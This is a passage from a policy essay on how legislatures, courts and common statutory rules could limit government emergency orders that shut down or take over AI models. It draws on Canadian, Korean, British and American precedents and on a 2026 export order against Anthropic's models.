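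Opposition grew. The House voted on 3 June to halt military action (Scripps News, *House approves war powers resolution, seeking end of US hostilities against Iran*, 2026), and the Senate followed on 23 June. Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, called this the first time since 1973 that both chambers had approved directing a president to remove forces from hostilities. But both chambers passed a joint resolution on Yemen in 2019, which Trump vetoed, so the claim is probably true only of concurrent resolutions. Neither form can easily bind a president who disagrees, because he can veto a joint resolution, and a concurrent one probably has no legal force after *Chadha*.

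The record of the war powers clock is a warning about rules that require legislative approval, but it applies only partly to AI. Withdrawing forces from a war that Congress has not authorised still requires an order from the president. If Congress does not approve the shutdown of a private company's model, however, the company can switch the model back on, and usually has a strong commercial reason to. The government would have to take fresh action to stop it. A government takeover of a model is more like a war, because officials already hold the model and have to give it up.

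A developer might still hesitate if the government claimed that the order had not lapsed and threatened fines. To prevent this, the law could set the time limit in calendar days from when the order is issued, leave out words like "hostilities" that the government can reinterpret, and require an officer of the legislature to certify publicly that the time has run out. It could also bar penalties against a company that relied on the certificate.

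### Canada, February 2022

Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 lets the government declare an emergency at once, but ministers must start seeking confirmation from both chambers of Parliament within seven sitting days. The emergency ends if either chamber refuses. A public order emergency also expires after 30 days unless the government renews it and Parliament agrees.

No government used the Act for 34 years, even during the pandemic. In early 2022, truckers and others protesting against Covid rules occupied the centre of Ottawa and blocked several border crossings. Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency on 14 February. It banned the blockades and told banks to freeze participants' accounts without a court order. Police cleared central Ottawa between 18 and 20 February, and the House of Commons cancelled a day of its debate because of the operation outside.

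MPs confirmed the emergency on 21 February by 185 votes to 151. Trudeau's Liberals had no majority, so they needed the New Democrats, a smaller party to their left. The streets were already clear by then, but Trudeau had hinted that he would treat the vote as a test of confidence in his government, so some MPs may have voted to avoid an election. The government revoked the emergency on 23 February, while the Senate was still debating it and after several senators had expressed doubts. Ministers said they no longer needed it. It is hard to know whether they also feared losing in the Senate, but the pending vote gave them a reason to stop early that American presidents don't have.

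The Act also requires a public inquiry after every emergency, with a report to Parliament within 360 days. The government chose the judge, Paul Rouleau, and wrote his terms of reference. More than 70 witnesses, including Trudeau, gave evidence in public. In February 2023 Rouleau reluctantly concluded that the government had met the Act's very high threshold. He found the factual basis less than overwhelming and thought that reasonable people could reach a different conclusion, as Canadian courts later did. He also found that better policing and more cooperation between governments could have prevented the emergency.

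The hearings revealed that Canada's intelligence service had concluded that the protests were not a threat to national security as defined in its own statute, a definition the Emergencies Act borrows. MPs had not known this when they voted. The service's director still advised Trudeau to declare an emergency, because he understood the Act to allow a wider reading. The government had a legal opinion about this but refused to release it, citing lawyer-client privilege, so the inquiry could not get the document that mattered most to the legal question, even though it was compulsory and led by a judge.

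### South Korea, December 2024

In South Korea, the president cannot veto the legislature's disapproval of martial law. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demand it. The Assembly has 300 members, so this takes 151 votes, and a member who cannot reach the chamber has the same effect as one who votes against lifting martial law.

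President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. He accused the opposition, which controlled the Assembly, of paralysing the state. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. Police closed the gates, and some members climbed the fence, including the 67-year-old speaker, Woo Won-shik. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his climb and asked the public to come. Special forces arrived by helicopter and broke in through windows, while staff blocked the corridors with furniture and sprayed fire extinguishers.

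At about 1 a.m. the 190 members who had got in, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to end martial law. The soldiers began to leave, and Yoon lifted martial law at about 4:30 a.m. If police had kept out 40 of those members, the vote would have failed.

The soldiers could probably have prevented the vote. The head of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him by telephone to drag the members out, and that he did not comply. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the citizens who had resisted and the soldiers and police who had carried out their orders passively. In May 1980, under an earlier constitution with a similar rule, soldiers sealed off the Assembly before members could meet to discuss ending martial law, and martial law continued until the following January.

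The legal rule still mattered in 2024. Members knew what they had to do and how many votes they needed. After the vote, a soldier who doubted his orders also knew that the president was legally required to withdraw them. The rule would help much less if, as in the coup argument, a president could send AI systems loyal to him instead of soldiers.

An approval rule would have changed Yoon's incentives. Under the Korean rule, he could preserve martial law by keeping members out of the building. If martial law had needed the Assembly's consent to continue past a few days, keeping them out would have ended it, at least legally. But an attack or a disaster could also keep a legislature from meeting, and a justified order would then lapse. The law could allow one short extension in that case, if the speaker certifies it and the president has no say. Secure remote voting would help too, though a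 government able to shut down data centres might also be able to interrupt the vote.

### How could legislators judge an AI order?

Korean legislators did not need secret evidence to know that martial law was unjustified. Legislators voting on an AI order would often have to decide whether a model can do what the government claims, and the government may hold much of the evidence. An approval rule lets them refuse, but legislators who cannot assess the claim will probably follow party leaders or defer to the officials who say they have seen the danger.

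The usual remedy is a committee that is allowed to see secret information. Congress has intelligence committees, and Canada's Emergencies Act provides for a joint committee whose members swear an oath of secrecy. In 2022, the Canadian Parliament did not set up its committee until March, after the emergency had ended. A committee for AI orders should therefore be in place, with cleared staff, before an emergency begins.

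Legislators can also be told secrets and still be unable to act on them. After a briefing on a secret surveillance programme in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney. He said he felt unable to evaluate the programme fully because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, and the programme continued. In 2011 another member of the committee, Ron Wyden, warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was interpreting the PATRIOT Act. His warning, which proved right, concerned the bulk collection of phone records, but secrecy rules kept him from explaining it, and Congress renewed the law.

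For an AI order, a committee could publish answers to a few fixed questions without revealing the evidence: whether the government showed it everything it asked for, whether the evidence supports the claim about the model, and whether a milder measure would be enough. Members in the minority could publish their own answers. The order could also lapse early if the committee reported that the government had withheld the evidence, which would give officials a reason to share it. A partisan committee might abuse that power, so perhaps the report should need votes from both parties.

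Rockefeller's other difficulty was technical, and to overcome it legislators need advisers who do not work for the executive branch. Congress had such advisers in its Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in 1995. The executive's main AI testers, at CAISI, belong to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. If legislators had asked them whether that order was justified, they could not have said no without contradicting their own Secretary.

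In June a small technical team working for Congress could have checked Amazon's jailbreak against other public models, as Rasser's proposed agency might have done. It could not have tested the suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, because that was a question about intelligence sources. The team would need access to powerful models and salaries competitive with the developers'. It would have little emergency work in most months, but routine testing of new models could keep it busy and familiar with them.

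Better advice will not make legislators independent. In the vote on the Canadian tariffs, 205 Republicans supported Trump even though they had enough information about tariffs and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts about the policy were widespread. But a few legislators can decide a close vote. Three Republicans' votes were enough to defeat the attempt to extend the ban on tariff votes, and a clear finding from a trusted adviser might change as many votes on an AI order.

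Canada's compulsory inquiry would suit AI orders well, because much of the evidence that is too sensitive to publish in the first week will be harmless once the developer has fixed the flaw. H.R. 9917 requires only a report to Congress from the Secretary who issued the order. An inquiry should have an independent chair, terms of reference fixed in the statute, and a right to see the government's legal advice, at least in private. A year is too long to wait for its report, because the developer may have replaced the model by then. With a ninety-day deadline, legislators would be more likely to have the findings before they next vote on emergency powers.

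## Will courts enforce the limits in time?

Courts have struck down several emergency measures, including President Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, but often a year or more after the measures took effect. To challenge a shutdown order successfully, a company needs a court that can hear the case, a judge willing to test the government's account of the danger, and a ruling that comes while the order still matters. Most legal argument concerns the first two requirements, but for an order that lasts a few weeks, the third may be the hardest to meet.

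### Steel mills and internment

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. A strike was hours away, and Truman said it would endanger the troops. A trial judge ruled against the seizure three weeks later, and an appeals court suspended that ruling the next day. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no authority to seize the mills. He returned them at once, and the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days.

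The justices asked who had the power to seize a mill, so they did not have to decide whether a steel shortage would have harmed the war effort. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents that power and declined. Later courts have treated Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion as the main guide. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, weakest when Congress has opposed it, and uncertain when Congress has been silent.

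*Korematsu v. United States* (1944) is the usual example of the opposite approach. Fred Korematsu, an American-born welder, stayed in his home town in California after a May 1942 army order excluded everyone of Japanese ancestry. Congress had backed such orders with criminal penalties, so the argument was about whether the danger justified them. Six justices accepted the army's claim that it could not quickly tell the disloyal from the loyal. Almost forty years later, researchers found that officials had withheld intelligence reports contradicting the general in charge, and in 1983 a federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction.

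The Supreme Court disowned *Korematsu* in 2018. But in the same ruling it upheld Trump's ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries, largely by deferring to his judgement about national security.

Justice Hugo Black wrote the majority opinion in both wartime cases, so differences in judicial temperament don't explain the different results. Judges seem much more comfortable deciding which official may do what than deciding how dangerous something is. A law that forbids shutdown orders longer than 30 days, or forbids officials to take possession of a model, is therefore easier for a judge to enforce than one that permits any order responding to a "credible risk", where the judge will probably defer to the officials.

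### The tariff ruling

The tariff case was of the easier kind. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate" imports, and in February 2025 Trump used it to impose tariffs. Six U.S. Supreme Court justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that when Congress lets presidents impose tariffs, it names tariffs expressly and usually caps their rate or duration.

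The government argued that courts cannot review a president's declaration of an emergency. The majority did not need to settle that, because the tariffs were unlawful even if the emergencies were real.

Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which officials need clear permission from Congress to claim a power of great economic or political importance. He refused to make an exception for emergency laws and quoted Jackson's remark from the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. The three liberal justices thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to rule out the tariffs. The three dissenters, led by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, thought the statute allowed tariffs and that the doctrine should not apply to laws about foreign affairs.

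This split matters for AI because an export control is a foreign affairs measure. Roberts rejected Kavanaugh's exception partly because the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone, and he left open how he would treat powers that presidents partly share. A company challenging an export order on an AI model therefore can't count on the doctrine, and would do better to argue about the meaning of "export".

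The judgment came on 20 February 2026, 384 days after Trump announced the first tariffs. Most of that time passed after the trial court had ruled. The Court of International Trade, which hears customs disputes, ruled against the tariffs on 28 May 2025, eight weeks after Trump announced the worldwide ones and about as long as the whole steel case took. The lower courts let the tariffs continue during the appeals, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains, so importers kept paying for almost nine months after they first won.

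### Nine days in Canada

Canadian judges did examine the danger itself, but they first ruled almost two years after the protest emergency of February 2022 had ended.

Canadian Frontline Nurses, a group that supported the protests, asked for an injunction on 18 February, while the emergency powers were still in force. Justice Richard Mosley dismissed the request because the powers had ended by the time he ruled, according to CFJC Today's *Judge dismisses bid to halt federal emergency measures, calling issue moot* (2022). He heard the full challenges in April 2023. On 23 January 2024, in the Federal Court's *Canadian Constitution Foundation v Attorney General of Canada* (2024), he ruled that declaring the emergency was unreasonable and beyond the government's powers.

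Mosley first had to decide who could sue. He turned some applicants away but let the Canadian Constitution Foundation, a campaign group, bring its case in the public interest. American federal courts, by contrast, require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury of its own. Mosley also held that the Emergencies Act's parliamentary committee and compulsory inquiry did not replace review by a court, as the law firm Torys notes in *Federal Court finds Emergencies Act orders exceed government’s powers* (2024).

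Three judges of the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously agreed with him on 16 January 2026 (*2026 FCA 6*). They accepted that a cabinet facing an emergency deserves a good deal of deference. But the Act required reasonable grounds to believe there was a threat of serious violence, and they treated that as a legal test for a court to apply. Blocked roads and lost trade did not meet it. The judges found very little hard evidence of violence apart from a cache of weapons that police had seized at Coutts, a border crossing in Alberta.

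The judges also held the gaps in the evidence against the government. The legal scholar Paul Daly, who helped one of the challengers' lawyers, explains this in Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026). If ministers doubted the intelligence service's finding of no threat, they could have asked for a second assessment before they acted. A senior official did request one on the day of the declaration, and a memo to Trudeau said it was coming, but nobody wrote it. When the government argued in court that the army could not have helped the police, the judges replied that the cabinet should have gathered evidence of that at the time.

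Testimony from the public inquiry helped the challengers in court. The government argued that the formal decision-maker was the Governor General and her council, so the court should see only the few papers that had reached her. The judges called that a fiction and allowed the testimony. They then reached the opposite conclusion from the judge who had chaired the inquiry.

These rulings are not final. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October to hear the government's appeal in *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), and deadlines for written arguments run until May 2027. A final decision on whether the nine-day emergency was lawful will therefore come more than five years after it ended.

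### The suit over Fable 5

Anthropic never challenged the June 2026 export order in court. It was negotiating with the officials who could lift the order, and a spokesperson said the company was grateful for the administration's "ongoing partnership". A small customer, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, sued instead. It sells drafting and case-management software to lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion filed in Washington on 23 June, asked the court to cancel the order, and said it would seek an injunction while the case went on.

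Legion could probably show the injury that American courts require, since it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had lost it. Its main claim, which Rasser quotes, was that the order exceeded "every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". It invoked the major questions doctrine from the tariff case. It also argued that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which the 1977 emergency law does not let the president control. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had not relied on that law, so this argument mainly blocked a defence the government might try later.

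No judge ruled on any part of the case. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the suit, as *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July. American courts can sometimes decide a dispute after it has ended, if the same plaintiff is likely to face the same problem again and it would again end too quickly to litigate. Legion could have made this argument, because Lutnick had kept the right to reimpose the controls. But it had its software back, and a small company has little reason to pay lawyers just to establish a legal principle.

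### How export law shields the government

Legion would have struggled even with more time. People who think a federal agency has acted unlawfully usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets a judge cancel a decision that is arbitrary or lacks evidence. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's export decisions from this kind of review.

A judge can still hear a claim that the department violated the Constitution, and perhaps a claim that it plainly exceeded its powers. The appeals court in Washington, which would have heard any appeal in Legion's case, considered the second kind of claim in 2022, when a Chinese clothing manufacturer sued to get off a Commerce Department blacklist (*Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo*). The court said that such a plaintiff must show that the department broke a specific, "clear and mandatory" prohibition,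 and the company failed to do so.

Under that standard, persuading a judge that using a chatbot is not an export might not have been enough. Legion would have had to show that the point was beyond reasonable argument, and Harvard Law Review went only as far as calling the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain". A judge would probably not have reached the factual question of whether Amazon's jailbreak was serious enough to justify a worldwide shutdown. H.R. 9917 would at least give a company an express right to go to an appeals court, but it sets no deadline for the ruling.

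Constitutional claims avoid the exemption, and Anthropic has won one. On 27 August 2026, about six months after the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally in doing so. She found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government and had no articulable basis to think it would sabotage its models (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The government was expected to fight the ruling, and a narrower case was still pending in Washington.

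So an American judge will sometimes question a claim of national security. Alan Rozenshtein had called the label legally dubious in Lawfare, but he thought the June order had a plausible legal framework. A retaliation claim against that order would also have been harder to prove, because Amazon's researchers had found an actual flaw, however minor, and Lutnick had given no reasons that a judge could compare with the evidence.

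### How long did each case take?

The days in the table run from the announcement of each measure or, in Korematsu's case, from the army order that he disobeyed.

| Measure | Time in force | First ruling against it | Highest court to rule so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of Japanese Americans, 1942 | 975 days | None while it lasted | Upheld on day 960 |
| Seizure of steel mills, 1952 | 55 days | Day 21, suspended on appeal | Struck down on day 55 |
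| Canada's public order emergency, 2022 | 9 days | Day 708 | Ruled unlawful on day 1,432, final appeal pending |
| Emergency tariffs, 2025 | 384 days | Day 116, suspended on appeal | Struck down on day 384 |
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | 18 days | None | None; Legion sued on day 11 |

In the two cases where a court ruling ended the measure, it was still in force mainly because the government did not want to end it. The June order lasted less time than even the judge in the steel case took to rule.

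Judges can move faster than this. Trump signed his first travel ban on a Friday in January 2017. A judge in Brooklyn blocked some deportations the next evening, and a judge in Seattle suspended most of the ban nationwide within a week. But those judges could see travellers stuck at airports, and the government had little specific evidence of danger. In an AI case, the government would be asking the judge to keep a supposedly dangerous model off, and nobody can undo a cyberattack if the judge wrongly allows it back on. Many judges would leave the model off until they understood the evidence, and the order might have ended by then.

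### What does a late ruling achieve?

A court can order money refunded even if it rules late. The justices left open how importers would recover the tariffs they had paid, but Kavanaugh wrote that the government might have to refund billions of dollars. An AI company would be worse off because the government collects nothing when it shuts down a model, so it has nothing to refund, and American law seldom lets a business recover lost profits from the federal government. Legion told the court that it could never regain the competitive position it was losing. A developer might win its case after it had retired the model.

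The ruling's greater benefit is for the next emergency. Lawyers will now tell Canadian ministers who want to declare one that economic disruption is not enough and that they should get the threat assessment in writing first. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association, which won the case, called the appeal ruling a major constraint on future overreach, according to JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026). The association could be expected to say this, but the government's decision to keep appealing suggests that it also expects the ruling to bind.

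Judges who rule later are also better informed. Mosley admitted in his reasons that he might have agreed with the cabinet if he had taken part in its decision in February 2022, and that he changed his preliminary view only after carefully studying the evidence and arguments. If the law had required him to rule within a week, he might well have approved the emergency. Such an approval can outlast the emergency, as Jackson warned in *Korematsu*, so a quick first ruling should be explicitly provisional and not count as a finding that the order was lawful.

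### Writing a faster court into the statute

Legislators could put the burden of proof on the government, as Rasser proposes. That burden changed the result in Canada, where the government lost largely because it had never collected the evidence it needed. The law also has to specify what the government must prove. Nobody can prove that a model will cause a disaster, so a fairer requirement would be to show that the model has the dangerous capability officials claim and that existing safeguards don't reliably prevent its use. The standard of proof could be "reasonable grounds" for the first week, then rise to "more likely than not" once the government has had time to run tests.

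A deadline for the first ruling would help only if the law also limited how long a measure could stay in force during an appeal. In both the steel and the tariff cases, the government lost the first ruling but kept the measure in force while it appealed. A statute could let an appeals court suspend a ruling against a shutdown order for, say, seven days, and for longer only if the judges find that the government is likely to win. This would give officials time to appeal a trial judge's serious mistake without letting them keep the order in force for nine months.

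American surveillance law already makes some emergency powers lapse automatically. In an emergency, the Attorney General can begin wiretapping a suspected foreign agent without a court order but must apply for one within seven days. If the court refuses, or the time runs out, the wiretap ends. The main advantage of a similar rule for AI orders is that the government would have to go to court even if nobody sued. In June the company with the most evidence preferred to negotiate. Under such a rule, it would not have had to choose between offending the officials and accepting the order.

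One objection to automatic lapse is that a dangerous model could return because a judge was slow, though one short extension would deal with that. Another is that judges may approve nearly everything. The surveillance court has refused very few applications, and it usually hears only from the government. An AI hearing would be less one-sided if the developer took part, but a developer that wants to stay friendly with officials might not argue very hard, so the court should be able to appoint somebody else to argue against the order.

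The advocate would need a security clearance, like the lawyers who see secret evidence in British deportation appeals. A well-known weakness of the British system is that once those lawyers have read the secret material, they generally can't discuss it with the person they represent without permission. This would be especially damaging in an AI case, because the developer's engineers are often the people best able to explain why an alarming demonstration is trivial. The advocate would therefore need an independent technical expert with the same clearance. The government should also have to give the developer the prompts and the model's answers, and withhold only how it obtained them. In June Anthropic had seen at least a demonstration of the jailbreak, so the advocate would have been most useful for examining the suspicion that a group linked to China had already used it.

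Under a seven-day rule, the Commerce Department would have had to defend its order before a judge by 19 June. Anthropic might still have lost, but it would have learned the government's reasons eleven days before the order ended. A week without a judge's review is acceptable when the order stops a model that might be dangerous. But a judge should have to approve a takeover order before it takes effect, because officials could copy the weights on the first day.

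## Can a government avoid the limits by using a different power?

Suppose Congress passed a shutdown law with a 30-day limit, an approval vote and a court hearing within a week. Those rules would cover only orders made under that law. The Commerce Secretary could still send a developer an export-control letter, which would not be subject to any of them. Substitution means using a legal power with fewer limits to avoid the limits on another.

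When several laws permit much the same action, a limit in one changes what officials do only if the other laws suit them less. The pandemic data fit this, since democracies with strong decree powers were much less likely to declare an emergency. Using a different law isn't always evasion, because legislatures write overlapping laws for different situations and officials may be picking the one that fits best. A useful test is whether the facts meet the conditions of the law they picked.

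### The emergency law Britain didn't use

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is Britain's general law for emergencies. The Law Society Gazette's *Disdain of past legislation* says the Act followed long consultation and was designed to combine very wide powers with legal and parliamentary oversight. Ministers can make emergency regulations that override almost any other law, but only if the need is urgent, the measures are proportionate, and existing law might not work or might cause serious delay. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. If Parliament is not sitting, it must return within five days.

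In 2020 ministers used two other laws. They wrote the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in four sitting days, and imposed the lockdowns in England under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. An urgency procedure in the 1984 Act lets regulations take effect at once and gives Parliament 28 days to approve them. *Civil Contingencies Act* (obiterj, 2020), a legal blog post, points out that long breaks don't count towards the 28 days, so approval can wait until an adjourned House returns. The first lockdown regulations took effect on 26 March, just after the Commons had risen for Easter, and MPs did not debate them until 4 May. Under the 2004 Act, the regulations would have lapsed in early April unless Parliament had approved them. By spring 2021 ministers had used the urgency procedure 86 times, according to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *COVID-19 and the use and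 scrutiny of emergency powers* (2021).

The government said that using the 2004 Act would have invited a legal challenge. Jacob Rees-Mogg, who managed its business in the Commons, told MPs that ministers had known about the virus for too long to claim the urgency the Act requires. Two witnesses defended the choice on practical grounds in evidence published by UK Parliament. One said that renewing the powers every month would have been untenable, and that an Act of Parliament was a better basis for measures such as the furlough scheme, which paid the wages of millions of people. The other pointed out that MPs had improved the Coronavirus Bill during its passage by securing the six-monthly review.

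*'Panicked' response to pandemic made for 'shabby' legislation* (2021) reported that academic critics called the alternatives "more rushed, less certain and less accountable". Lent (2020) asked in *We have special legislation to cope with crises like Covid* whether ministers had avoided the 2004 Act because of its emphasis on scrutiny. The Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee took a milder view in *Parliamentary Scrutiny of the Government's handling of Covid-19* (2020). It was not convinced that the 2004 Act was unusable, and thought ministers could have used it as a stop-gap while Parliament examined the Coronavirus Bill properly.

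The stop-gap argument seems right to the extent that the furlough scheme explains why Britain needed a new Act, but not why ministers used the 1984 Act for the lockdowns. Ministers had a better case on the legal risk than their critics allow. The 2004 Act is a last resort, so the existence of a usable public health law was an argument against using it. Its drafters had put strict safeguards in a law that officials may use only when looser laws are inadequate. A government could bypass a carefully limited AI law in the same way if that law were written as a last resort and left the export rules unchanged.

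### The 150-day tariff

On 20 February 2026, the day the Supreme Court struck down his emergency tariffs, President Trump proclaimed a 10% surcharge on most imports (Federal Register, 2026). He used Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a surcharge of up to 15% for up to 150 days to deal with "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficits. Only an Act of Congress can extend that period. The surcharge began on 24 February, so without an extension it had to end on 24 July.

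The law firm Foley (2026) called this a "bridge tariff", meant to keep up the pressure while officials prepared something more durable. On 12 March, 16 days after the surcharge began, the US Trade Representative opened 60 investigations under Section 301 of the same Act, which covers unfair foreign trade practices, on the complaint that 60 trading partners did not do enough to keep out goods made with forced labour. Mondaq's *Global Tariffs, Repackaged* (2026) reports a finding against all of them on 2 June and new tariffs from 24 July. Mondaq's *New Section 301 Tariffs Demonstrate Rededication To U.S. Trade Policy* (2026) reports that Congress had not extended the surcharge, which expired at 12:01 that morning. The new tariffs, of 10% to 12.5%, replaced it at the same moment.

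The time limit did at least end the surcharge, which expired while a legal challenge was still on appeal. The trade court had ruled against the surcharge on 7 May, finding that the deficits Trump cited were not the kind Congress meant in 1974. An appeals court then suspended that ruling, saying it "may be incorrect", according to Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation* (2026).

ABC News' *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (2026) reported that the forced-labour findings covered countries that supply 99% of US imports, and that the senior Democrat on the House tax committee called the justification "too convenient to be taken seriously". An official replied that some countries had tightened enforcement after the first proposal and earned a lower rate, which is some evidence that the forced-labour purpose was real.

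The next step looks more like a replacement for the tariffs the Court had struck down. On 25 November the Trade Representative proposed further Section 301 tariffs on 14 economies, this time for producing more than their markets need. Hunton's *USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) shows that six of the proposed rates are identical to the old ones. Two more, for Singapore and Vietnam, would fall to the old rate if those countries reached a satisfactory agreement. The investigations covered particular manufacturing sectors, but the tariffs would apply to nearly all goods. Justice Brett Kavanaugh had predicted in his February dissent that other statutes might justify most of the same tariffs.

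After losing the first power, the administration still had to refund importers, accept a flat 10% tariff for five months, and hold investigations and hearings it had previously skipped. Importers can comment on the November proposal until 5 January 2027, and the government has not set a date for collecting the proposed tariff. Section 301 requires more procedure than the short-term power it replaces, but, as News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026) explains, its tariffs last four years and can be renewed.

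The forced-labour tariffs took 134 days from the opening of the investigations to the first payments, within the 150-day limit. An expiry date on an AI order would have the same weakness if officials could use the time to prepare a second order under another law. They would need almost no time if they used export controls, because a letter imposing them takes effect on arrival.

### Ten days in June

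The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dated 2 June 2026, told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for reviewing the most capable AI models. The Director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were good enough at hacking to be covered. Developers could then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Trump had postponed signing a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he feared it would weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

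Ten days later the Commerce Department sent the letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The June order disclaimed mandatory licensing, but its text offered little protection. The disclaimer covers only the section that sets up the voluntary scheme. A later clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers untouched, and another makes the order unenforceable in court. The president could have revoked even a broader disclaimer by signing a new order.

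This is a looser case of substitution than the other two, because the voluntary scheme contained no power to stop a release, and agencies had until 1 August to design it. Once Anthropic had declined to withdraw Fable, officials who wanted it offline needed some compulsory power. The export letter required less than the main alternatives. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind the failed tariffs, would have required a declared emergency, and it exempts informational materials. Officials have not published their reasons for choosing the letter, so it is unclear whether they were avoiding those limits or just using the power the department knew best.

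### Which US powers could reach AI?

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), written for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, surveyed existing powers to see whether the government could track and license AI without a new law. It concluded that the government could not do so comprehensively. But an emergency order needs much less than a licensing system. The table takes the powers from the paper's list that are most relevant to restricting or directing a developer, and adds the main limits on each.

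| Power | What officials could do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Require a licence to supply models, software or chips to foreigners | Must concern an export; very little court review; no end date for an order |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block dealings in which foreigners have an interest | Declared emergency over a foreign threat, renewed yearly; exemption for informational materials |
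| Defense Production Act, Title I | Put government orders first and allocate scarce resources | Must serve national defence; allocation across the civilian market needs a finding of scarcity; Congress must renew the power periodically |
| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Demand information from developers | Cannot itself stop a model; Congress must renew the main information power too |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Close or take over electronic devices, possibly including servers | Presidential proclamation of war, public peril or another emergency; compensation for owners |
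| Federal contracts and funding | Refuse to buy from a developer, or attach conditions | Affects only companies that want federal money; no punishing a company for its speech |
| Foreign investment review | Block or unwind a foreign stake | Needs a foreign investor |
| Consumer protection law | Act against unfair or deceptive practices | The Federal Trade Commission must prove a violation |
| Atomic Energy Act | Restrict nuclear weapons data | Covers only that subject |

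Bullock and his co-authors expected the government to make more use of export controls, and it did. Courts have since ruled against the emergency tariffs and the Pentagon's supply chain label, which relied on the other powers. President Biden's 2023 order, which used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety tests, is defunct, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Congress had last renewed that Act in 2019, until September 2025, so any later use depends on a further renewal.

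Critics of Biden's order argued that the Defense Production Act is about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues thought this a weak objection to a reporting rule. But if the critics are even partly right, the Act is better suited to making a developer serve the government, which is closer to a takeover, than to switching a model off. Section 606(c) could also support a takeover, since it allows the government to use what it seizes. The memorandum rated use of section 606(c) as unlikely, and extending a law about radio equipment to data centres would be a stretch. But a government losing in court under its other powers might still try it.

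### Common rules and repeal

One remedy is to write minimum rules that apply whichever law the government uses. After the pandemic, the Commons committee similarly wanted any new emergency Act to have safeguards as strong as those in the 2004 Act. For AI, the rules would have to depend on an order's effect. A statute could say that any federal order that makes a widely used model unavailable must come with written reasons, expire after 30 days and go before a judge within a week, even if officials call it an export control.

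A government can avoid common rules if they apply only to powers with a particular label, or if other statutes can exempt powers from them. The National Emergencies Act is supposed to be a common framework, but it applies only to powers that require a declared emergency, and the June letter did not require one. Later statutes can override the Administrative Procedure Act, but only if they do so expressly, as the export control law of 2018 did.

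A rule about orders would also miss informal pressure. When officials first demanded on 12 June that Anthropic take the models down, there was no order to review. Congress could require officials to record any such demand and report it to a committee within a few days. Officials could still make these demands, but they could not count on keeping them private.

Repealing the overlapping powers is simpler in principle. Repeal would suit section 606(c), since nobody seems to have planned for it to apply to computers, but the government needs export controls to keep chips and model weights from hostile states, just as Britain needs its public health law for ordinary outbreaks. For export controls, Congress could instead remove only the overlap, by providing that letting someone use a model on an American server is not an export. The House's January bill would do the opposite and bring remote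 access under export control.

### Exclusive-means clauses

An exclusive-means clause allows officials to take a particular kind of action under only one specified law, while leaving other laws in place. The best-known example failed for more than five years.

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978, after investigators found that presidents of both parties had used wiretaps against political opponents. The law required a court order for most national security wiretaps inside the United States. It made its procedures and those for criminal investigations the "exclusive means" of electronic surveillance, and made unauthorised surveillance by officials a crime. Even after a formal declaration of war, the Attorney General could authorise surveillance without a court order for only 15 days.

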